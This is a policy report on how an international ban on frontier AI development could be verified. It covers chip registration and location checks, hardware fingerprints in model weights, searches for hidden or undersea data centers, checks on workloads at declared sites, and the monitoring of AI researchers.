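New chips are easier to monitor than existing ones because inspectors can register them before anyone can hide them. The MIRI draft would place inspectors and cameras in the factories to count components at each stage of production and make sure defective parts are destroyed. For existing chips, inspectors have to reconstruct years of sales and resales from documents that some of the parties falsified.

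Manufacturers could also build a location check into new chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret cryptographic key and returns it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must come from within 1,000 kilometers. Several servers can narrow down the area. Network delays can make a chip appear farther away than it is but never closer, so an honest owner with a slow connection may fail the test.

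The main weakness is that someone could extract the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart warn that a device in the approved place could then answer for a chip somewhere else, so they think location checks probably require better protection against tampering than chips have had. A second processor could be installed alongside older accelerators, but inspectors would have to find them first, so the method does little about chips that are already missing. Location checks also don't show what a chip is computing.

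The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips sold abroad, starting 180 days after enactment. Exporters would also have to report signs that a chip had gone to an unauthorized place or user. The bill is meant to enforce export controls and would need to go much further to support a worldwide ban. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where the largest owners are based, or chips that Chinese companies make for themselves.

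### Traces in published model weights

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, described a way to learn about hidden hardware from the models it produces. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines open-weight models and concludes that developers started six recent Chinese models on Blackwell chips, which require a U.S. license to export to China. The six come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

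Before training, software fills a model's parameters with pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores. Hopper chips have 132 cores, Blackwell B200s and B300s have 148, and GB200s and GB300s have 152, so the same seed places the numbers in different positions depending on the number of cores. Training changes most of the numbers, but a few survive, such as those for words or symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for ones that would reproduce the surviving values.

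A search that large will produce some matches by accident. DePue calculates that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, and his best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

He then repeated the initialization of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a real B300, which reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of parameters exactly, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report. This is strong evidence that the method can tell the two chip generations apart.

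The results had little independent confirmation by mid-November. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked them, but he does not name the researchers. According to Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue's public code came with data for only five sets of weights, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

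The traces identify the hardware that generated the model's initial weights, but the developer could have moved the model to other chips before training. Specially configured AMD accelerators could in principle leave the same pattern. DePue rules them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks them very unlikely for the other five models. The weights don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese company renting Blackwells in Malaysia would leave the same trace as one using smuggled chips at home.

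The method also cannot count chips directly. DePue estimates from the size of each model and its training data that the runs needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells each, assuming the models were trained on that type of chip. The same calculation gives a range of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, which includes the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the wider range for a single new model, Kimi K3, is 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

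The technique would be most useful to a regime for checking countries that had joined. Inspectors could require the weights of every legal model and look in them for traces of hardware that its developer had never registered. A covert project would not publish its weights, and developers who know about the method can avoid leaving the trace. Even before DePue's work, a senior American official believed that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the American chips it had used, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

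### Gaming cards

The stock estimates above leave out gaming graphics cards, which can also train AI models. Nobody keeps a register of them. Manufacturers sell tens of millions a year, so well over 100 million are probably in use, although most are old or weak. Nvidia's RTX 4090, its top gaming card of 2022, performs about 165 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit mode commonly used for training, or a sixth of an H100's speed. Ten million such cards would have the same total rated speed as about 1.7 million H100s.

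They would do much worse in a large training run. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,100 gigabytes before the computer processes any data. That fits on 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, but it would need 47 RTX 4090s with 24 gigabytes each. The cards must then constantly exchange results. H100s in the same server use special links that carry up to 900 gigabytes per second, while the RTX 4090 has only an ordinary computer connection with about a fourteenth of that capacity. Six RTX 4090s also use nearly four times as much power as the H100 they replace.

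These limits matter less for smaller models, fine-tuning and inference, where each card can do more of its work alone. Smugglers evidently see some value in the cards, since the shipments C4ADS traced included processors of the type used in the RTX 4090.

Registering every gaming card would mean tracking private households and a large second-hand market, mostly to monitor harmless machines. A regime could instead register only the most powerful cards at the factory and require sellers to report bulk orders. The MIRI limit of 16 H100-equivalents equals about 96 RTX 4090s, far more than a household would typically own. A buyer who slowly bought cards from private sellers would escape the reporting rule, but would take a long time to assemble the equivalent of even a thousand H100s.

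### China's own production

Foreign companies' records are one of the most useful checks on a government that might cheat. Every Nvidia chip appears in the records of an American designer and, usually, a Taiwanese factory, and these can be compared with what a Chinese owner declares. But a chip that Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces may appear only in Chinese records, so foreign inspectors would need permanent access to these companies, which Plan A assumes they would get.

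High-bandwidth memory may be the best place to check a count of AI chips, because few factories can make it and a shortage of it probably limits Chinese output more than the supply of processors does. That limit will weaken as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. The Korea Times reports that Huawei has moved its next AI chip up to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. According to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Chinese developers increasingly combine Huawei's chips with others, and there is no public indication of what hardware trained more than 40% of the models it examined.

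For now, most of China's AI chips are foreign. Each year that its domestic chip production grows before an agreement would add chips that the other side could trace only with China's help.

### How many chips would remain hidden

A researcher at MIRI has suggested that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a serious search, while stressing that nobody knows. The other published guess for the remainder is Plan A's 1.5%. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips sit in data centers too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

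| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of the 20 million in existence at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher, low end | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Plan A, applied to the world stock | 300,000 | 1.5% |
| MIRI researcher, high end | 500,000 | 2.5% |
| Smuggled to China, Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 3.3% |

At the end of 2025, Plan A's threshold of 1.5% of the world's chips fell within MIRI's range. In autumn 2026, 1.5% of the stock of about 40 million chips is 600,000, which is already above that range. Plan A's deal does not begin until 2029. If annual sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year through 2028, which is far from certain, 1.5% of the stock would be about 5 million H100-equivalents.

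But the worldwide remainder would be spread among many owners, and a covert project could use only the chips it controlled. Plan A's main concern is a government that hides 1.5% of its own chips. If Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is right, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents on its territory at the end of 2025, so its hidden share would be around 30,000. What a government could train with that many chips depends on how long it has and how good its methods are.

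Getting the number that low would require a much better search than any so far. Customer records for the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents tend to end at a shell company or a false address. Even if investigators found every other chip in China, they would still have to find 95% of the smuggled ones to leave only 30,000. They might manage it with full access to Chinese data centers and company accounts, but a government hiding chips would have good reason to limit that access. Plan A's 98.5% is therefore better read as a target for a cooperative search than as a prediction of what inspectors would achieve against a state determined to hide its chips.

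## Finding undeclared data centers and hidden training

An accurate count of missing chips does not show where they are or what the other chips are doing. A regime therefore has to search both for undeclared sites and for prohibited work inside declared sites, where inspectors know about the chips but can't easily tell what they are computing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found more attention to declared sites than to undeclared ones. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

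### What a hidden site looks like from outside

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at about 10 kilowatts, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore draws about 130 megawatts (MW), and a cluster of 10,000 about 13 MW. The visible signs fade quickly below that size:

| H100s | Power | Visible signs if the owner hides nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large cooling plant and power connection |
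| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Sites with a given amount of computing power will also shrink over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need only 1.2 MW after five years. A covert project benefits only if it can obtain new chips, so a regime that tracked all new production would limit covert projects to the efficiency of the chips they already had.

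### Electricity, heat and satellite images

A data center draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A utility could pick out such customers from its records, but many of them would have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing hundreds of megawatts, and smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. A site with 100 H100s would be hard to single out among millions of mid-sized customers.

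A cheating government may also control the utilities that own the records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that other states could obtain grid data through espionage. Even complete grid data would miss a site powered by its own generators.

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask. The equipment that removes the heat may be easier to recognize than the heat itself. About 10,000 H100s fit into a building of 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so seeing one beside such a small building would be a good reason to look closer.

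Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations, and uses repeated satellite images to follow construction from land clearing to the finished roof. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. Aircraft provide more detail but need access to the country's airspace.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect unconcealed data centers above 10 MW. They base this on an automated classifier that recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The detection rate doesn't show how many ordinary buildings a worldwide search would flag. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

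Knowing who owns a chip does not mean knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner, but its public search identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. The search covered only large sites. Epoch AI warned that many data centers under 100 MW could escape notice and together hold a lot of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

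Deliberate concealment makes all this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

These detection limits are far too high for the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 1e24 FLOP. A 10 MW site could hold about 7,700 H100s, which could perform 1e26 FLOP in a year, a hundred times the draft's threshold. About 80 H100s could reach the threshold in a year while drawing 0.1 MW, and no physical method described here could distinguish a site that small from an ordinary business. Remote sensing can therefore help find a large hidden project, but it can't be used to enforce the threshold.

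### Suppliers, informants and challenge inspections

The builder of a hidden site has to buy transformers, chillers and network equipment as well as chips. Wasil and colleagues propose comparing a region's imports with the needs of its declared data centers, and asking banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. One American bank's report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme, and authorities seized more than $100 million. Import and bank records can reveal a buyer long before a building is finished. But they miss domestic products and anything bought before monitoring began, and the chip smuggling cases show how well a shell company can hide the final customer.

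Informants can reveal a site's purpose, which may not be visible from outside. Wasil and colleagues recommend legal protection, secure reporting channels and financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and awarded $83 million to three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch. Scher and colleagues add that people inside a secret AI project may fear superintelligence, but warn that a government could see foreign rewards as payment for betraying the country.

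The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each of 500 insiders had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.995^500, or 92%. With 50 insiders, it would be 22%. A government could reduce both figures by choosing loyal staff and restricting their contact with foreigners, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors hold regular in-person interviews.

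A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit an undeclared site at short notice, can establish whether the suspected chips are there. Inspectors must first know which site to visit, a limitation that also hampered past weapons inspections. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical body would rely mainly on member states' intelligence services for this information. The host might delay inspectors while it moves the chips, or refuse them entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a regime could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

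### Data centers on the seabed

Seawater could both hide and cool a data center. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could train a frontier model in an underwater data center and whether others would notice. They reviewed existing underwater data centers, then made rough engineering estimates for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. They did not test any sensors at sea.

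Existing underwater data centers are much smaller. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran a sealed module off Orkney, Scotland, with 864 servers that used 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues estimate that a frontier cluster would need 150 to 200 MW. Their estimate is higher than the 130 MW above because they include more network equipment and possibly denser chips. They imagine 75 to 100 pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

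Supplying an underwater data center with power and cooling would be fairly easy, but maintenance would be a serious problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Many of these faults require a technician to replace a part or reconnect a cable. The operator would have to raise the sealed pod to make these repairs or install enough spare equipment to work around the faults.

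Satellites would probably not detect the heat. The warming of the sea depends on how much water flows past the pods:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing).

If 200 MW of heat spreads across a width of 100 meters and mixes to a depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second would limit the rise in water temperature to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually much faster. In calm water such as a lake, the rise could be 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite might detect.

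Underwater microphones could detect the hum of the cluster's transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometers away. Foreign monitors would usually have to place them inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would probably need sonar images of the seabed to confirm a detection.

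An undersea data center is easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the shipyards that build pressure vessels.

Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible for a wealthy state, but much harder to build than one underground or inside an ordinary industrial building. A search for hidden sites should therefore concentrate on land. Their estimates concern a very large cluster, however, and the study is less reassuring about smaller projects. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need only about eight pods, suffer interruptions less often and leave a weaker trace.

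### Training across many sites

A covert project could also divide its chips among several buildings. The usual difficulty is communication between them. *Agora* (2026) describes a common method called data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. After each step, the groups exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. They average these gradients, update their copies and begin the next step together.

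For a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, each group has to send about 140 gigabytes at every step. That takes a fraction of a second over the special links inside a server, but about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Distributed training reduces this traffic by letting each site work alone for many steps between exchanges or by compressing the updates. In February 2025, Clark reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut would reduce the 19 minutes to about 11 seconds.

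According to Scher and Thiergart, Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers, but it used its own very fast network. Training over the ordinary internet has reached a smaller scale. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, and a later project, Consilience, has 40 billion. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes its 72-billion-parameter model as substantially larger, in both size and compute, than any earlier run on globally distributed hardware. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a public run that divided a 7.5-billion-parameter model among the participants, so none of them had to hold all of it.

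Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens and so used about 6e22 FLOP. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text would need about 4e23 FLOP, a seventh of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. That is a small training run for a leading company, but it is close to half of MIRI's limit.

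Distributed training makes sites harder to detect because each data center can be too small to recognize in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers, each holding 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 MW, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes. They think a government determined to cheat would accept a 30% higher cost to train this way.

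However, more sites also give investigators more chances. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, investigators would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and that site's staff, suppliers or network connections could lead them to others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes a similar argument about an evader who keeps every site below the monitoring limit. Such a network would need tens of thousands of nodes and technicians to visit each one.

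That argument works for a very large run but is much weaker near the 1e24 threshold. Five clusters of 16 H100s could do that much computation in about a year if they lost little speed to communication. A regime would be more likely to prevent this by registering the chips than by searching for the buildings, and Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips for the same reason.

### Prohibited work inside declared sites

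At a declared site, inspectors have to check that the owner has described the chips' work correctly and left nothing out. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three for the machines and three for the people who run them:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Some features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
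| Network taps | External devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Research |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power or other signals to estimate total compute use | Research |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, with uncertain results |
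| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | In use for other treaties, but hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so using several would guard against the failure of any one. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and it covers thousands of chips running for months, not small clusters. They also expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

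The sensor layer depends on compute accounting, in which the owner declares every job in a log like the one Larsen and Dean propose. Inspectors choose random pieces of the declared training and rerun each one from a saved copy of the model, on a cluster that both sides trust. If the result matches the owner's next saved copy, the declaration was probably true for that piece. Sensors then estimate how much compute the whole site used, and any compute beyond what the declared jobs needed could be hidden work.

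Detecting a hidden training run in a declared data center requires very accurate accounts of how its chips are used. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, a hidden run of 1e24 FLOP over a year would take up only 0.8% of capacity. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the possible computing time, even though chips spend much of that time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems that make this harder: estimating how efficiently a job should run, and detecting code or data designed to fool a partial rerun.

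Several research groups are trying to recognize training from power use alone. During training, chips repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication, so their power use may rise and fall at a regular rate, while answering users draws power less regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how an inspector could look for this rhythm at a facility's power meter. However, the equipment supplying the power may filter out the relevant frequencies before they reach the meter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200, including episodes in which researchers hid training within a declared job of answering users. Recognizing such episodes would be much harder across thousands of chips run by a government trying to deceive inspectors than on laboratory hardware.

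A simpler option is to restrict what the hardware can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the gradients for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But better methods for distributed training would weaken the restriction. Also, 128 H100s could reach 1.7e24 FLOP in a year without an outside connection, so a regime that adopted the MIRI limit would need smaller groups.

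The measures available today are fairly basic. Inspectors can count chips, question staff, and shut down hardware they can't verify. Some current chips also support confidential computing, which keeps code and data in a protected area and produces a signed statement of what software is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable at limited scale for work that is not very sensitive, but not yet for a state's most sensitive computations.

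The shortage of tested designs and people to develop them is probably a more serious obstacle than money. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop on AI treaty verification, which about 40 people attended. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

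### How much several methods add up to

If each method has its own chance p of exposing a covert project, and the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

combined detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If five independent methods each had a 30% chance of finding a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If all five succeeded or failed in the same cases, the chance would be only 30%, because the other four would find nothing the first missed.

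Real methods fall between these extremes. An underground site may defeat both satellites and aircraft, while a small workforce reduces the risk from whistleblowers, interviews and spies at the same time. Suppose half of all covert projects are hidden so well that no method works, and each method has an independent 60% chance against the other half. Each method would still catch 30% of projects on average, but the combined chance of detection would be only about 49%. Another year of searching would raise that to just 50%, whereas with full independence the chance would rise from 83% to 97%.

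The regime should therefore choose methods that fail for different reasons. Chip records, for example, do not depend on what a building looks like, and an informant may know about a site that never appeared in any purchase record. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real covert AI project. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

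### The trade-off between inspection and secrecy

Governments that intend to comply with an agreement may still refuse inspections, because the access inspectors need to judge compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this tradeoff helps explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting state without exposing too much about the inspected one, and sometimes no such level exists.

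Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks applies this argument to AI. It begins with the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required the inspections.

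Missile silos are comparatively easy to verify because satellites can see them and they have one obvious purpose. Biological weapons are much harder, since the same equipment can make vaccines, beer or a biological agent. AI data centers fall between the two. They are large and visible, but one cluster may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. An inspector checking for a prohibited training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how its best developers organize their work.

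Daley therefore proposes that a regime make its checks "filterable". The inspected state should be able to confirm exactly what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, and it should be possible to separate the answer about compliance from all other information. No one has shown that this could work against a determined state. By combining even a series of very limited reports with satellite images and hiring records, analysts may be able to work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Future AI systems may also extract more from stored reports than anyone can today, which could make governments less willing to share data.

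Harack (2026) is more optimistic and argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make checks credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. In one such check, the developer would first give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and its training records. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about their contents but would no longer match if someone changed them. A secure computer would then compare the fingerprint with the actual records, rerun a random sample and report only whether the sample passed. Both sides would have to trust that computer, including its chips and the building that houses it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

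Such checks address the secrecy problem mainly at declared sites, because the owner has to submit records before a computer can examine them. At a suspected undeclared site, someone still has to go inside to see whether it contains AI chips. The owner of a secret military site with no AI chips would have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out.

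## Controlling algorithms and monitoring researchers

Inspectors can switch off or remove AI chips they find at a suspected site, but they can't do the same with a better training method, which may fit in a few pages of text. The MIRI draft also restricts research because any chips the inspectors missed will become more useful every year if researchers keep finding such methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold.

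Better methods can partly make up for worse chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on superior chips and performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures.

### How much hardware a new method needs

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a strict limit on chips might also limit research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined this using 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

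About two-thirds of the innovations used less computing power than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used less than 1e22 FLOP, according to a summary by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Work below those limits would escape the MIRI draft's chip monitoring and training approvals. The transformer's inventors worked on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. One H100 could repeat all their published experiments in a little over a day.

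The compute figure covers all 36 innovations, 24 of which took less than 1e22 FLOP. Nine of those took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and needed only a brief test. Some of these tests still required a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

The hardware figure is less reliable because Barnett's list gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those 23, 15 used less than 16 H100s. Ten of the 13 with no hardware listed used more than 1e22 FLOP, so many of them probably ran on larger clusters. If all 13 did, the share of innovations that used less than 16 H100s would be 42%.

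The study also leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. It covers only pre-training methods in open models, so it provides little information about reasoning training or companies' secret methods. These omissions make the research appear to have needed less compute than it did. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully than these researchers did.

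Developing new methods also takes increasing amounts of compute. Excluding the nine that took almost none, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, by 2028 the median compute would reach about 1e24 FLOP and the median hardware around 1,000 H100s. Chip limits might then slow research more than in the past, but Barnett doubts they would slow it dramatically on their own.

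A covert team would also have to test whether its ideas work in large models. Scher reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that many ideas succeed in small experiments but scale poorly. The list of approved techniques described earlier would stop the team from running larger tests on monitored chips, but not on chips it had hidden.

### What MIRI would restrict

The MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

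- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build
- distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The coalition's technical body would divide this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which members could not carry out, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay unrestricted.

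That boundary would be difficult to apply because a more efficient way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general-purpose one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher admits that the group does not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, leaves the definition open and asks how governments could check that others were complying. He catalogs 28 tools in four groups:

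| Target | Tools | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A small team may leave few traces |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, monitoring of work devices | Staff could do prohibited work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, screening of requests to AI models | Hidden chips escape the checks |
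| General spread | 3 | Protection of methods, data and research-capable models | Nobody can recall what has already spread |

Scher ranked the tools informally by cost and benefit. Some would take years to develop. Five, such as public orders from national leaders to obey the ban, are meant to prevent violations rather than detect them.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most against covert projects. Police could also run sting operations, in which they pose as recruiters for an illegal project and see who accepts. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue search warrants for files and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search might find evidence even if the chips were gone.

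Declared organizations are easier to check because they have to cooperate. An AI system could read all their code and report only whether it contained a new training method, without showing trade secrets to the inspectors. The inspectors would have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody could fool it. Organizations could also register research plans in advance and have several employees from different divisions sign statements that no prohibited work was under way. Signed statements take little effort, but Scher thinks they would be useless against a highly competent cheater.

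The last group is meant to keep methods, training data and AI systems that can do research from reaching people who might misuse them. If leading companies stopped publishing and leaking, outsiders would have to rely on the open-source community's knowledge, which Scher thinks might be several months behind.

### Whistleblower rewards

Scher models rewards on the American securities program mentioned earlier, which has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010. A regime that exposed a secret government project might collect no penalties to fund a reward, so its members would have to put up the money in advance and decide how much to pay for a tip.

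An informant would also need protection from their own government. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, forbid retaliation against informants and their families, and require members to offer them asylum and safe travel. The asylum provision has precedents in American law. A 1949 law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle in the United States with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

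A government already hiding a project would probably ignore the rule against retaliation. It could also take away the staff's passports or stop their families from leaving the country, so asylum would help only people who could get out.

### Embedded auditors

Embedded auditors work full-time inside the organization they check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both place auditors in selected organizations, especially former AI developers. For example, OpenAI might stop building new models and only sell products based on existing ones, while the auditors checked that its staff did no prohibited research.

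Auditors would need access to code, records of experiments and the staff themselves. They could notice a team whose work did not match any product, or a computing bill that nobody could explain. But AI research, unlike a reactor's equipment, does not have to stay in the building. A researcher can work out an idea at home and test it on a rented machine. Scher suggests monitoring software on work devices and, if that proves too weak, secure offices where staff may not bring phones or laptops. A less intrusive option is for the organization to keep records that inspectors can request, although it could leave things out.

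### Tracking the people who matter

Tracking individual researchers is realistic only if few people can advance the leading models. Scher and colleagues counted a total of 2,708 contributors named in the documentation of six model families, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They roughly doubled this to 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists.

They think the people critical to progress probably number in the hundreds. They cite an interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. Broader definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

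Under the MIRI draft, governments would track where former AI researchers worked, and American and Chinese officials would interview them, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. If a well-known specialist left a job and gave no convincing account of the next one, investigators would have a lead. Tracking 500 people this way would be far easier than tracking 70,000.

Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current speed if the top 500 people stopped working on it. At that slower rate, the compute needed for a given capability would still fall about 39-fold in ten years, assuming it now falls threefold a year. Legal penalties would discourage many others, and Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the total effort spent on frontier research to between 1% and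 10% of its earlier level. Neither guess comes from a model or a survey.

### Programs for former Soviet weapons scientists

Governments can also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to states that wanted a bomb. The International Science and Technology Center was established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in contact with scientists abroad. Scher and colleagues see the center as a model for supporting AI researchers who lose their work because of a ban.

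It is hard to say how much such a program achieves, because nobody knows how many scientists would otherwise have worked for a foreign weapons program. The program also depends on the host government, and Russia withdrew from the center in 2015.

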